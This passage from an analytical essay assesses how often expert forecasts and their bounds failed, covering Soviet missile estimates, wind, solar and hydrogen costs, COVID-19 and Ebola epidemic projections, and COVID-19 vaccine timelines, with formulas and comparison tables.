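In both episodes, analysts gave an indirect argument more weight than the physical evidence. They relied on geological surveys to dismiss what the calcium seemed to indicate, and on beliefs about Soviet aims to conclude that missiles must exist at sites they had not found. Both sets of forecasts were overprecise, with ranges too narrow to include what happened, but a planner who knew this would still not have known which end to extend.

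The bomb and missile questions also differed. The earliest date for the bomb depended on how fast the Soviet Union could work, and its leaders gave the project top priority. The number of missiles depended much more on what they chose to build. The 1957 estimate was only that the Soviet Union *could* have 500 ICBMs, so the small force of 1961 does not prove it wrong. The February 1960 figures are a clearer failure because they described the build-up the agencies considered probable.

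Institutional interests may have raised the missile estimates. A large Soviet force would have made the Air Force's own bombers and missiles easier to justify, and the Air Force gave the highest figures from August 1960 onwards. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Interests cannot explain the whole overestimate, though, because even the Army and Navy forecast of August 1960 was more than twelve times too high.

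Stoertz's list of influences on the estimators includes Sputnik, Khrushchev's boasts, the cut in Soviet bomber production, Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles and fears for American nuclear forces. It does not include the 1949 failure to foresee the Soviet bomb, so it doesn't directly support the idea that the missile gap was an overreaction to that failure.

Some estimates from the same period held up better. The September 1961 report that sharply cut the ICBM figure also estimated 250 to 300 launchers for Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. That figure was essentially unchanged from June, and the new intelligence strongly supported it.

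## Expert forecasts of wind, solar and other energy costs

The intelligence analysts rarely gave a probability that their limits would fail. Energy researchers often ask experts for one, so energy forecasts are easier to score. In 2015 a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California asked wind power experts what wind energy would cost in 2020, 2030 and 2050. For each year the experts gave a median estimate, a low estimate with a 10% chance that costs would be lower, and a high estimate with a 10% chance that costs would be higher.

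*Forecasting Wind Energy Costs and Cost Drivers* (Wiser and Seel, 2016) reports that 163 of the 482 people invited took part in its survey, including 22 whom the team had picked beforehand as leading experts.

The survey asked about the levelized cost of energy, the lowest price per megawatt-hour at which a project covers its construction, running, financing and tax costs without subsidies. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy*, give the formula. Leaving out tax, it is

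cost per MWh = 1,000 × (*K* × *c* + *M*) / (8,760 × *f*), where *c* = *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1).

Here *K* is the construction cost per kilowatt, *M* is the yearly running cost per kilowatt, and *f* is the plant's average output as a share of its maximum. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and *c* is the yearly payment needed to repay one dollar over *n* years at a real interest rate *r*. A hypothetical wind farm costs $1,500 per kilowatt to build and $40 per kilowatt a year to run, produces 40% of its maximum output and lasts 25 years. Its electricity costs about $45 per megawatt-hour at 6% interest and about $42 at 5%. Cheaper borrowing can therefore lower the cost of wind power without any technical progress, so the team asked the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and materials prices.

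### The 2015 wind survey against actual costs

The table below compares the median expert's answers with estimates of the actual figures. Those estimates are from *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021), which drew on several published sources. "Offshore" means turbines fixed to the seabed.

| Change in cost since 2014 | Onshore | Offshore |
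|---|---|---|
| Median estimate for 2020 | −10% | −10% |
| 10% bound for 2020 | −20% | −20% |
| **Actual change by 2019** | **−28 to −36%** | **−28 to −49%** |
| Median estimate for 2030 | −24% | −30% |
| 10% bound for 2030 | −44% | −43% |
| Median estimate for 2050 | −35% | −41% |

By 2019, wind costs had already fallen past both of the experts' 10% bounds for 2020. Onshore costs had also fallen further than the median expert expected by 2030 and, on the highest estimate of the decline, further than expected by 2050. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) acknowledges that the experts "got it wrong".

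Costs fell faster than the vast majority of the 163 experts had allowed for, even in their low-cost estimates. Because the experts were all forecasting the same industry, the survey counts as only one or two misses, though large ones. If the median expert's uncertainty about onshore wind costs in 2020 followed a normal curve centred on a 10% fall, with a 10% chance of a fall greater than 20%, then the chance of a fall of at least 28% would be about 1%, and of at least 36% about one in 2,000.

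### Why wind power became cheaper so quickly

Interest rates and materials prices fell after 2015, but the experts had been asked to ignore such changes, so it would be unfair to count them against the forecasts. Wiser and colleagues estimate that these changes explain perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Subtracting five percentage points from the actual fall in cost leaves 23 to 31%, which is still beyond the 20% bound.

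Wiser and colleagues are less certain about the rest. Many governments replaced fixed payments for wind power with auctions, which may have pushed prices down more than the experts expected. Offshore, rising demand led companies to produce foundations and other equipment on an industrial scale, and developers set aside less money for unexpected costs as they gained experience.

Turbines also grew faster than expected. The experts had named turbine size as the most important source of savings. They expected the typical offshore turbine in Europe to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030, but it had already reached 7 by 2019. Onshore turbines in Europe and North America were also ahead of schedule. In all three cases, 44 to 48% of the growth expected over 16 years came in the first five.

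Extrapolating past trends would not have predicted onshore wind costs much better than the experts did. Engineers often describe such trends with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity ever built doubles. The long-run rate for onshore wind was 10 to 20%, but from 2014 to 2019 it was 35 to 46%. Those later rates and the fall in costs imply that total capacity grew by about two-thirds. At the old rates, that much growth would have cut costs by only about 8 to 15%, close to the median expert's forecast of 10%.

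Most other forecasters were more pessimistic than the surveyed experts about onshore wind costs. According to Berkeley Lab, the median forecast in the wider literature was an 11% fall by 2030, and the US Energy Information Administration expected costs to rise by 13% between 2018 and 2022. The forecasters seem to have missed a real change in how fast costs fell. That makes the experts' central estimates more understandable, but their 10% bounds should still have allowed for such a change.

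### Which wind experts did better

Wiser and colleagues scored each expert on their first five years of forecasts. For offshore wind, the preselected leading experts did better than the others. For onshore wind, people who knew whole wind systems did better than specialists in components, and so did people who knew more than one region of the world. The kind of organization an expert worked for made no detectable difference.

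The more accurate experts had also given lower costs and left a wider gap between their median and low-cost estimates. Their accuracy may not reflect greater skill, since different experts would have scored best if costs had risen. Costs instead fell much faster than almost anyone expected, which favoured experts who gave low estimates or left a wide gap on the low side, whether or not they had good reasons.

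The wind experts in the survey were too pessimistic over these five years, which counts against the common suspicion that people who work in an industry exaggerate its prospects. Wiser and colleagues had worried about such exaggeration.

### Solar power and the comparison with trend models

Expert forecasts for solar power had already failed in a similar way. In 2009 and 2010, researchers at Harvard asked experts for ranges for the cost of solar power in 2030 under various levels of public research funding. By 2019, eleven years early, prices had fallen below those ranges. The forecasts can't be judged conclusively until 2030, because prices might rise again, but they would have to rise a long way.

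In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 experts about the price of solar panels. The answers suggested that some type of panel was very likely to reach $1.20 per watt by 2030, but only seven experts thought $0.30 was more likely than not. By 2023 a complete large solar plant cost roughly $0.50 per watt, according to pv magazine. Panels are only part of that cost, so they were far below $1.20 and very probably below $0.30. This error was milder than Harvard's, because giving an outcome a 40% chance does not rule it out.

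These cases might have been chosen because they are famous failures. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested expert forecasts more systematically in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used all six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and actual costs: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They compared the experts' forecasts for 2019 with those from four simple trend models, each using only data available at the time.

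The models come in two families. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, as in the learning rates above. If *x* is cumulative production, then

cost = *A* × *x*^(−*b*), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*).

An exponent *b* of 0.32, for example, gives a learning rate of about 20%. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Researchers can also use a model's past errors to set the width of its forecast ranges, which people find hard to do for their own judgments.

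The models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost in 2019, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, the research centre where one of the team worked. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. For 2030, Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did.

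But both methods were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. That would have affected several of the technologies at once, so the six results are not independent. Even if they were, five or more of six unbiased forecasts would be too high about 11% of the time. In CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary, a member of the team says it "remains to be seen" whether costs will keep falling faster than forecast.

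More recent forecasts suggest that the pessimism persisted. pv magazine describes a study of published projections for solar, wind and batteries in which about half of the projected costs for 2050 were level with current prices. Some 2050 forecasts for large solar plants were 30% above current prices. *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025), which compiles figures from 114 studies, also describes many projections as too pessimistic, above all for solar power and batteries. Most of these projections are single numbers or scenarios without probabilities, so they are evidence about the direction of the errors but not about whether experts' 10% bounds are too tight.

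### Wind costs after 2020

The same team surveyed 140 wind experts in 2020. These experts started from the new, lower costs but expected percentage falls similar to those in the 2015 survey, in the low-cost and high-cost scenarios as well as the median one. Experts therefore do not seem to have become much less certain about the future. Wiser and colleagues report that the median expert expected costs to fall by 2035 by 27% for onshore wind and 35% for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. For onshore wind this implied a learning rate of about 13%, back in line with the long-run trend.

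Wind costs have not fallen steadily since then. In 2024 the global average rose by 3% onshore and 4% offshore, according to *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). In 2025 both averages fell, to $33 per megawatt-hour onshore and $78 offshore, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). IRENA explains that more expensive capital largely offset the savings from cheaper equipment that year. The agency expects costs to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than before.

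It is hard to tell whether the 2020 survey's estimates for 2025 held, because the survey and the agency's averages measure somewhat different things. The table gives a rough comparison in 2014 dollars, based on a rise of about 36% in US consumer prices from 2014 to 2025. The survey figures are calculated from the published baselines and percentages.

| Cost per MWh, in 2014 dollars | Onshore | Offshore |
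|---|---|---|
| 2015 survey: 10% bound for 2050 | $37 | $79 |
| 2020 survey: median estimate for 2050 | about $29 | about $46 |
| Actual global average in 2025 | about $24 | about $57 |

On these figures, the global averages in 2025 were already below the 10% bounds that the 2015 experts gave for 2050. The onshore average was also below the 2020 survey's median estimate for 2050, so it was presumably below the estimate for 2025 too. The offshore average was close to what the 2020 experts expected for 2035.

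Comparing the 2020 forecasts with the global average cost probably makes the experts look worse than they were. IRENA reports that China, where costs are low, built three-quarters of the world's new wind capacity in 2025, but 85 of the 97 people who answered the onshore questions in 2020 were forecasting costs in Europe or North America. A shift of construction towards China lowers the global average even if costs in those two regions don't change. The comparison suggests that the experts were again too cautious about the world as a whole, but it can't show whether they were wrong about the regions they were forecasting.

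### Hydrogen and direct air capture

Some clean technologies have progressed more slowly than experts expected. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) predicted the cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. They also predicted how much carbon dioxide companies would remove by direct air capture, which uses machines to take the gas out of the air. The table compares their median forecasts for 2024 with the results, both taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

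| | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the domain experts had predicted, and companies captured one-sixtieth as much carbon dioxide as the experts had expected. The superforecasters were also too optimistic, but by less. These errors appeared within about two years of the forecasts, whereas the wind experts had been forecasting five years ahead.

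These are errors in central forecasts, so they don't show how often the same people's 10% bounds failed, but they do show that a planner could go wrong by assuming that every clean technology will beat its forecasts. The air capture question also resembles the one about Soviet missiles, because the answer depended on how many plants companies chose to build as well as on how well the machines worked.

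### Do small, mass-produced units explain the difference?

A popular explanation is that costs fall fastest for small, mass-produced units. A solar panel maker gets many more chances to improve its product than a company that builds a few large plants, each adapted to its site. If this is right, planners could tell in advance which forecasts were likely to be too cautious.

Solar panels and batteries fit this explanation well. The installed cost of large battery systems fell by close to 30% in 2025 and was about 95% lower than in 2010, according to Dardour and colleagues. The trend models' cost forecasts for 2030 also fit it. Meng and colleagues found that these were lower than the experts' forecasts for more modular technologies (those made up of many standard units) and higher for less modular ones. The 2030 costs aren't known yet, but if the models are right, the experts have been too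 pessimistic about modular technologies and too optimistic about the rest.

Wind power fits this pattern less well. Turbines became cheaper partly by becoming larger, because a wind farm with bigger turbines needs fewer of them. Offshore wind farms are huge projects in difficult places, yet by some estimates their costs fell by almost half in five years. Their builders standardized some of the equipment, so unit size may matter less than how often a company can repeat the same design.

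Green hydrogen is harder to explain this way, since electrolysis cells are small units that factories can mass-produce. Only one of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues studied failed to beat the median forecasts for 2019, so at least one of the two kinds of cell they included was cheaper than forecast. Yet hydrogen was still far more expensive in 2024 than forecasters expected. A buyer of hydrogen also pays for electricity, the equipment around the cells and the construction of the plant, which may not become cheaper at the same rate. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that even with the same learning rate, projections for electrolysis plants differ widely depending on whether analysts treat the parts of a plant, the types of cell and the regions of the world as learning together or separately.

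The best evidence for the explanation comes from a method in which experts assess a technology's design instead of its future cost. Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's components were and how much builders had to adapt them to each site, then matched the ratings to the learning rates of past technologies with similar scores. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. This result is promising, but it covers only three technologies, and the researchers ran the test after the costs were known. A fairer test would be to publish such ranges for technologies that companies have barely begun to build and later compare them with actual costs.

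## Estimates of how far COVID-19 and Ebola would spread

An epidemic can pass an upper bound within days, whereas the wind experts' bounds took years to fail. In April 2020, about two weeks into the UK's first lockdown, researchers at Cambridge asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how severe the COVID-19 pandemic would be by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared their answers with what happened.

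Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, but 19 were epidemiologists and one was a virologist. Everyone gave a best estimate of four quantities and, for each, a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

| By 31 December 2020 | Median expert | Median member of the public | Outcome | Expert coverage | Public coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
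| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

Overall, 44% of the experts' ranges and 12% of the public's contained the outcome, according to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, a summary of the study.

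Experts and the public each overestimated some figures and underestimated others. The median expert expected less than half as many UK deaths as occurred, but more than twice the actual worldwide death rate per infection. Members of the public overestimated both death rates several times over and underestimated UK infections by a factor of about 25.

The four questions provide less evidence than they seem to. The UK counted its deaths directly, but Recchia and colleagues estimated the other three outcomes, each time relying on the same Imperial College London study of death rates. The experts also answered an informal survey that reached them through social media. Recchia and colleagues warn that official advisers, who have more reason to be careful, might do better. They also suspect that asking for a best estimate first made the ranges narrower, although Selvidge's students missed less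 often when asked in that order.

### Disease modellers in March 2020

Epidemic specialists made similar errors a few weeks earlier. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of American infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020, each answered by 15 to 22 people. On 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers estimated the smallest, most likely and largest number of cases that the United States would have reported by 29 March.

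The actual count was 139,061. Recchia and colleagues worked out from a published chart of the answers that this exceeded the largest numbers given by 15 of the 18 modellers. Even if the modellers meant their ranges as 80% ranges and not as absolute limits, most were much too low. Their errors were correlated, so this is close to a single large miss. McAndrew and Reich later asked for percentiles instead, to make clearer what they wanted.

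They also averaged the experts' probabilities into one combined forecast. Its 80% range for 29 March, 10,500 to 81,500, was too low as well. Its range for 22 March, less than a week ahead, had an upper limit of 24,180, but the count reached 33,404.

The combined forecasts look better over the whole series. Each week the modellers predicted the number of cases by the following Sunday. Their combined median was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% too high in the other nine. The 2.5% average understates the size of the weekly errors, because overestimates in other weeks offset a large underestimate in the 16 March survey. But the combined 90% ranges contained the count in all 13 weeks. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would achieve that about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with good calibration or with ranges that were somewhat too wide.

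Averaging the experts' forecasts helps because the combined forecast covers a wider range when they disagree. If only one of 18 experts expects a very large number, the combined forecast still gives it a chance of up to about 6%, while most of the individual forecasts give it none.

The same experts also forecast US COVID-19 deaths in 2020. In five surveys from 16 March to 4 May, their combined central forecasts ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the reported total was 336,802. All five ranges contained that total, but some were so wide that it was likely to fall inside them. The range in the first survey began at 6,000 deaths, and the range from 30 March ended at 1.7 million. On 16 March the experts had given a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. By contrast, US government scientists announced a high-end estimate of 240,000 on 31 March, and deaths passed it before the end of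 the year.

### Why upper bounds fail during rapid growth

If cases double every *d* days, the number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. With a doubling time of three days, six days contain two doublings. An expert who is wrong by six days about how far an epidemic has progressed will therefore be wrong by a factor of four about the number of cases.

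Suppose cases double every three days and an expert expects 40,000 on a certain date. If the epidemic runs six days behind the forecast, there will be 10,000 cases, and if it runs six days ahead, there will be 160,000. A range that allows equally for both errors has to extend four times as far above the central estimate as below it. Adding and subtracting 30,000 gives a range of 10,000 to 70,000, which covers a six-day delay but fails if the epidemic is two and a half days early.

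The American forecasts for 29 March missed by roughly that margin. Reported cases rose from 33,404 to 139,061 in the preceding week, doubling about every 3.4 days, probably in part because of wider testing. The combined forecast's upper limit of 81,500 was about 40% below the final number, but at that pace the count passed it less than three days before the target date. Forecasts for the end of the year could fail almost as quickly. In a German survey of the public in mid-March, which Recchia and colleagues describe, deaths passed the median forecast for December after 16 days.

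Exponential growth can also make forecasts too high. If cases have been doubling every three days and the spread then slows, a forecaster who extends the old trend will soon predict several times more cases than occur.

### The UK's worst case for the winter of 2020

In the summer of 2020 the UK government adopted a reasonable worst-case scenario for the coming winter so that hospitals and local authorities could plan. *Update on planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020), by the government's epidemic modelling advisory group, SPI-M-O, set out the scenario's assumptions on 29 July.

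| Period | Assumption |
|---|---|
| August | New infections double once |
| First half of September | New infections double again |
| Mid-September to end of October | Government measures keep infections roughly level |
| November | Infections double every two weeks |
| December to March | People have half their normal contacts outside the home, with schools open |

The Spectator's *Covid in winter 2020, a worst-case scenario* reproduces a plan that assumed 85,000 deaths from July 2020 to March 2021, with a peak of 800 a day in late February.

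SPI-M-O gave no probability for this scenario but wrote that a worse one was "a realistic possibility". It noted that the autumn peak might be larger and earlier, and that the government might respond late or weakly. A reasonable worst case is supposed to exclude only highly unlikely extremes, so the modellers seem to have thought this scenario was not pessimistic enough to qualify as one.

The scenario had 12,000 to 13,000 new infections a day in England from mid-September to the end of October. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement* (2020) reported that, according to the national infection survey, infections still matched the scenario on 16 September. A week later, SPI-M-O wrote that the epidemic was "close to breaching" it. The table compares the scenario's daily infections with the modellers' estimates.

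| Date of statement | New infections a day in England | Comparison with the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 10,000–45,000 | Likely to exceed it within two weeks |
| 7 October | 27,000–57,000 | Infections and hospital admissions above it |
| 14 October | 43,000–74,000 | Daily deaths now level with it |
| 21 October | 53,000–90,000 | Deaths above it too |

The infection survey gave lower figures, but even these rose from 17,200 a day at the end of September (reported by SPI-M-O on 7 October) to 35,200 in mid-October, almost three times the scenario's level. On 8 October, the government's main scientific advisory committee noted that infections and admissions exceeded the planning levels and asked officials to work out how to update the scenario (*Sixty-first SAGE meeting on Covid-19*, 2020).

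Under the scenario, infections would quadruple in November, reaching about 50,000 a day in England at the end of the month. The modellers estimated that the real epidemic had passed that level by 21 October, almost six weeks earlier than in the scenario.

The main reason seems to be that the measures did not work as the scenario assumed. The government announced new restrictions on 22 September, but a month later SPI-M-O estimated that each infected person was still infecting 1.2 to 1.4 others on average. Infections stay level when that number is about 1. If daily infections had kept doubling every two weeks, as the scenario assumed for the first half of September, they would have risen from 12,500 on 16 September to about 71,000 by 21 October. That is near the middle of the modellers' range for that date, so the failure to stop the growth can account for the whole breach.

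Whether the scenario failed depends on how it was used. It described what would happen if the government stopped the growth in mid-September, and that claim was never tested because the growth did not stop. But the scenario was clearly too low as a planning limit for hospitals. Hospital managers needed to know how many patients might arrive whatever the government did, and the scenario left out the possibility that government action would fail, which was one of the main ways for things to go wrong.

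Later scenarios dropped this assumption. SPI-M-O's *Long term scenarios* (2020), dated 31 October, describes preparatory work for a new worst case with no further policy changes and more social contact in winter. The same day, The Independent's *Second wave death toll set to surpass 85,000 forecast* (2020) reported that advisers thought deaths could exceed the original total.

Even without a change of policy, a limit for several months ahead would have been hard to set. On 30 September, SPI-M-O estimated that infections were doubling every 8 to 14 days. At those rates, daily infections would grow to between 8 and 38 times their starting level in six weeks. The modellers warned that their projections became much less certain beyond two weeks.

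### Ebola in 2014

The best-known forecasts of the West African Ebola epidemic were far too high. In autumn 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million cases by late January 2015 if nothing more was done. Akst's *Study: Ebola Predictions Overstated* compares this and other forecasts with the much smaller epidemic that followed. *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact* gives the final count as 28,616 reported cases, about one-fiftieth of the CDC's projection.

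That comparison exaggerates the error, because the 1.4 million included an estimate of unreported cases. The CDC's figure for reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone was 550,000, which *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* lists among several early overestimates. That figure was still 19 times the final count for the whole region.

Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian (2020), in *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions*, collected 35 predictions researchers made during the Ebola epidemic. Twenty-five were too high, and only 13 came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. The errors ranged from 89% too low in Guinea to about 9,500% too high in Liberia.

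Twelve of the predictions were worst cases that assumed no intervention. Eleven of these were too high, so only one failed as an upper bound, which is about what one would expect from a set of 10% bounds. Seven predictions were best cases that assumed governments and aid agencies would carry out every planned intervention, and four of those were also too high. These four were slow-side misses, because the epidemic was smaller than the modellers' most hopeful scenarios.

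Nadella and colleagues' counting method may have made the record look somewhat worse. Only three of the 17 studies predicted deaths, so for the others they multiplied predicted cases by a death rate, using 50% where a study gave none. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) gives totals of more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths, a rate of about 39%. Using 50% instead would inflate a prediction of deaths by about a quarter. That could make a nearly correct forecast count as wrong, but it cannot explain the enormous errors.

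Much of the error came from expecting exponential growth to continue. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, discuss slower patterns, in which the doubling time lengthens during the epidemic. Suppose total cases grow with the square of time. Between day 30 and day 60 they quadruple, which looks like a doubling every 15 days. A forecaster who extends that rate to day 120 will predict 16 times as many cases as on day 60, but there will be only four times as many. This kind of error grows the further ahead one forecasts. *Forecasting the 2014 West African Ebola Outbreak*, a review of 26 papers, found that forecasts less than two months ahead tended to be more accurate.

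Ebola forecasts have also underestimated spread. During a 2018 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers published regular forecasts from statistical models. The forecasts from just before cases accelerated in early October scored especially badly because they did not include the rise.

Forecasts of other epidemics have also erred in both directions. Nadella and colleagues give these examples.

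| What researchers forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SARS cases in Canada by June 2003 | 4,432 | 188 |
| H1N1 influenza cases in the US by June 2009 | 2,000–2,500 | 100,000 |
| COVID-19 cases in Wuhan by April 2020 | 190,000 | 50,339 by mid-May |
| COVID-19 cases in Italy by 31 May 2020, worst case | 50,562 | Over 230,000 |

Although these examples are not a random sample, they show that an epidemic can reach more than four times a stated worst case, as Italy's did, and that always revising forecasts upwards would sometimes make them much less accurate.

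### When a warning changes the outcome

The CDC projected 550,000 Ebola cases without further intervention, but governments and aid agencies then intervened on a large scale. Their response may explain some of the gap between that projection and the 28,616 cases recorded, and the projection may have helped prompt the response.

Action against the epidemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The four best-case forecasts that were too high had already assumed a full response, so action can explain those errors only if the real response was stronger or more effective than the modellers assumed. The epidemic also slowed while the vast majority of people were still susceptible, possibly because people differ greatly in how much contact they have with patients. If the virus reaches the most exposed people first, it may then spread less easily among everyone else, even without new measures.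 People may also have become more careful without having heard any forecast.

The same difficulty affects the most famous COVID-19 forecasts, which Nadella and colleagues also cite. These forecasts projected up to 2.2 million deaths in the United States and 510,000 in Britain if the pandemic continued unmitigated. Both countries reported far fewer deaths in 2020, but both restricted daily life, so the lower totals neither refute nor confirm the forecasts. If forecasters could attribute every overestimate to the response, no worst case that assumes no intervention could ever be found too high.

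A fair score has to treat the condition as part of the forecast, so the forecaster should describe it precisely enough for someone else to judge later whether it held. If it did not hold, the forecast counts as untested, as does a forecast of an earliest date that is still in the future. "Decisive action in mid-September" is too vague, because the government could say that it had acted on 22 September. "Measures that stop infections from rising by 30 September" would be much easier to check.

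Forecasters can also give a separate number for each policy. In April and May 2020, McAndrew and Reich asked their experts to predict cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington state both with and without a loosening of restrictions. Only one forecast in each pair can be checked against the actual case count, but forecasters don't know in advance which one, so they have a reason to take care over both.

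Planners still need a single overall probability, which depends on how likely the action is to work:

P(exceed) = P(works) × P(exceed if it works) + P(fails) × P(exceed if it fails).

Suppose there is a 70% chance that restrictions stop an epidemic from growing. If they do, there is a 5% chance that hospital admissions exceed the planning limit, and if they don't, the chance is 90%. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 30%, but a modeller who assumes the restrictions will work would put it at only 5%.

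Some parts of a conditional forecast can be tested whatever the government does. As SPI-M-O pointed out, most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, so new restrictions can hardly affect a two-week forecast of deaths. On 21 October 2020, SPI-M-O published two six-week projections, one assuming that current trends continued and one assuming very strict measures from 26 October, and wrote that reality was "highly likely to fall between the two". Unlike either projection, that statement was an unconditional forecast that anyone could check six weeks later.

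Comparing places that acted with places that did not can mislead, because governments tend to impose restrictions where an epidemic is growing fastest. The places that do nothing are therefore often those with the mildest outbreaks. Scoring no-intervention worst cases only in those places will make the forecasts look too pessimistic, even if they were well calibrated across all places. An alternative is to wait until the epidemic is over, put the measures that governments actually took into the original model, and check whether it gives the right number of cases. The modellers must leave everything else in the model unchanged, because by then they know the answer and could adjust the model to fit it.

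## Expert dates for a COVID-19 vaccine

*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 vaccine specialists in late June 2020. They had a median of 25 years' experience with vaccines, and 20 of them worked in Canada. Each gave a soonest date, a best guess and a latest date for three milestones: results from a field trial with at least 5,000 participants, a vaccine for the people at highest risk, and a vaccine for the general public. The last two questions were about "the USA and/or Canada".

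The table compares the average answers from the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* with what happened. The last column gives the time from the event to the first day of the soonest month.

| | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual | How early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 | 3 weeks |
| Vaccine for high-risk groups | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 | 7 weeks |
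| Vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | 19 April 2021 | 6 weeks |

The first actual date is the day Pfizer announced early results from its trial of 43,538 people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. Three days later, American hospitals began vaccinating health workers and nursing homes in Quebec began vaccinating residents. By 19 April 2021 every US state had opened vaccination to all adults. Canada's largest provinces did so in May, still before the specialists' earliest date.

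All three milestones came early, but they count as roughly one miss, because an early trial result brings the other two forward. Kane and colleagues reported median answers, so at least half the specialists must have given soonest dates that were too late. The specialists attached no probability to those dates. If they meant that there was a 10% chance of an earlier date, a single miss is weak evidence that they were overconfident.

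The errors were also fairly small. In late June, the specialists' soonest date for a vaccine for high-risk groups was about 31 weeks away, and the vaccine reached those groups in 24. As a share of the time remaining, that error was about half the size of the CIA's July 1948 error about the Soviet bomb. The specialists' best guesses were further off, by almost four months for the trial and four and a half months for the general public.

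Most of the error arose before anyone received a dose outside a trial. The experts' soonest dates implied two months between the trial results and the first doses for high-risk groups, but this took only five weeks. They also implied about four more months until a vaccine was available to everyone, which was almost exactly right. The American rollout began badly, with unused doses and too few staff, according to AJMC's *A timeline of COVID-19 vaccine developments in 2021*.

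### Other forecasts from 2020

Many doctors were more pessimistic than the specialists. In *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey from 2020, 23% of physicians expected that no useful vaccine would ever arrive, and 44% thought one would take at least twelve months. Most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed in May 2020 for *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* correctly thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, though that left room for one as late as November 2021.

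US officials talked about a vaccine reaching the general public in early 2021. That was a few weeks too optimistic, but much closer than the specialists' best guess of September or October.

The most detailed forecast appeared in October. McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, asked 16 vaccine experts how likely candidates were to pass each stage of testing and how long each stage would take. They then ran 30,000 simulations of more than 200 candidates, drawing at random which ones succeeded and when. They counted full or conditional approval by a strict regulator, such as the FDA or its European counterpart, but not emergency authorisation.

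The model by McDonnell and colleagues gave a 1.7% chance of a vaccine approval by the end of 2020, 14% by the end of January 2021, 50% by the end of April and 85% by the end of 2021. The European Union granted the Pfizer vaccine conditional approval on 21 December 2020, an outcome within the model's 1.7%. Interpolating between the first two figures puts the model's 10% bound at about 20 January, a month too late. Even with more optimistic inputs, an approval did not become more likely than not until January.

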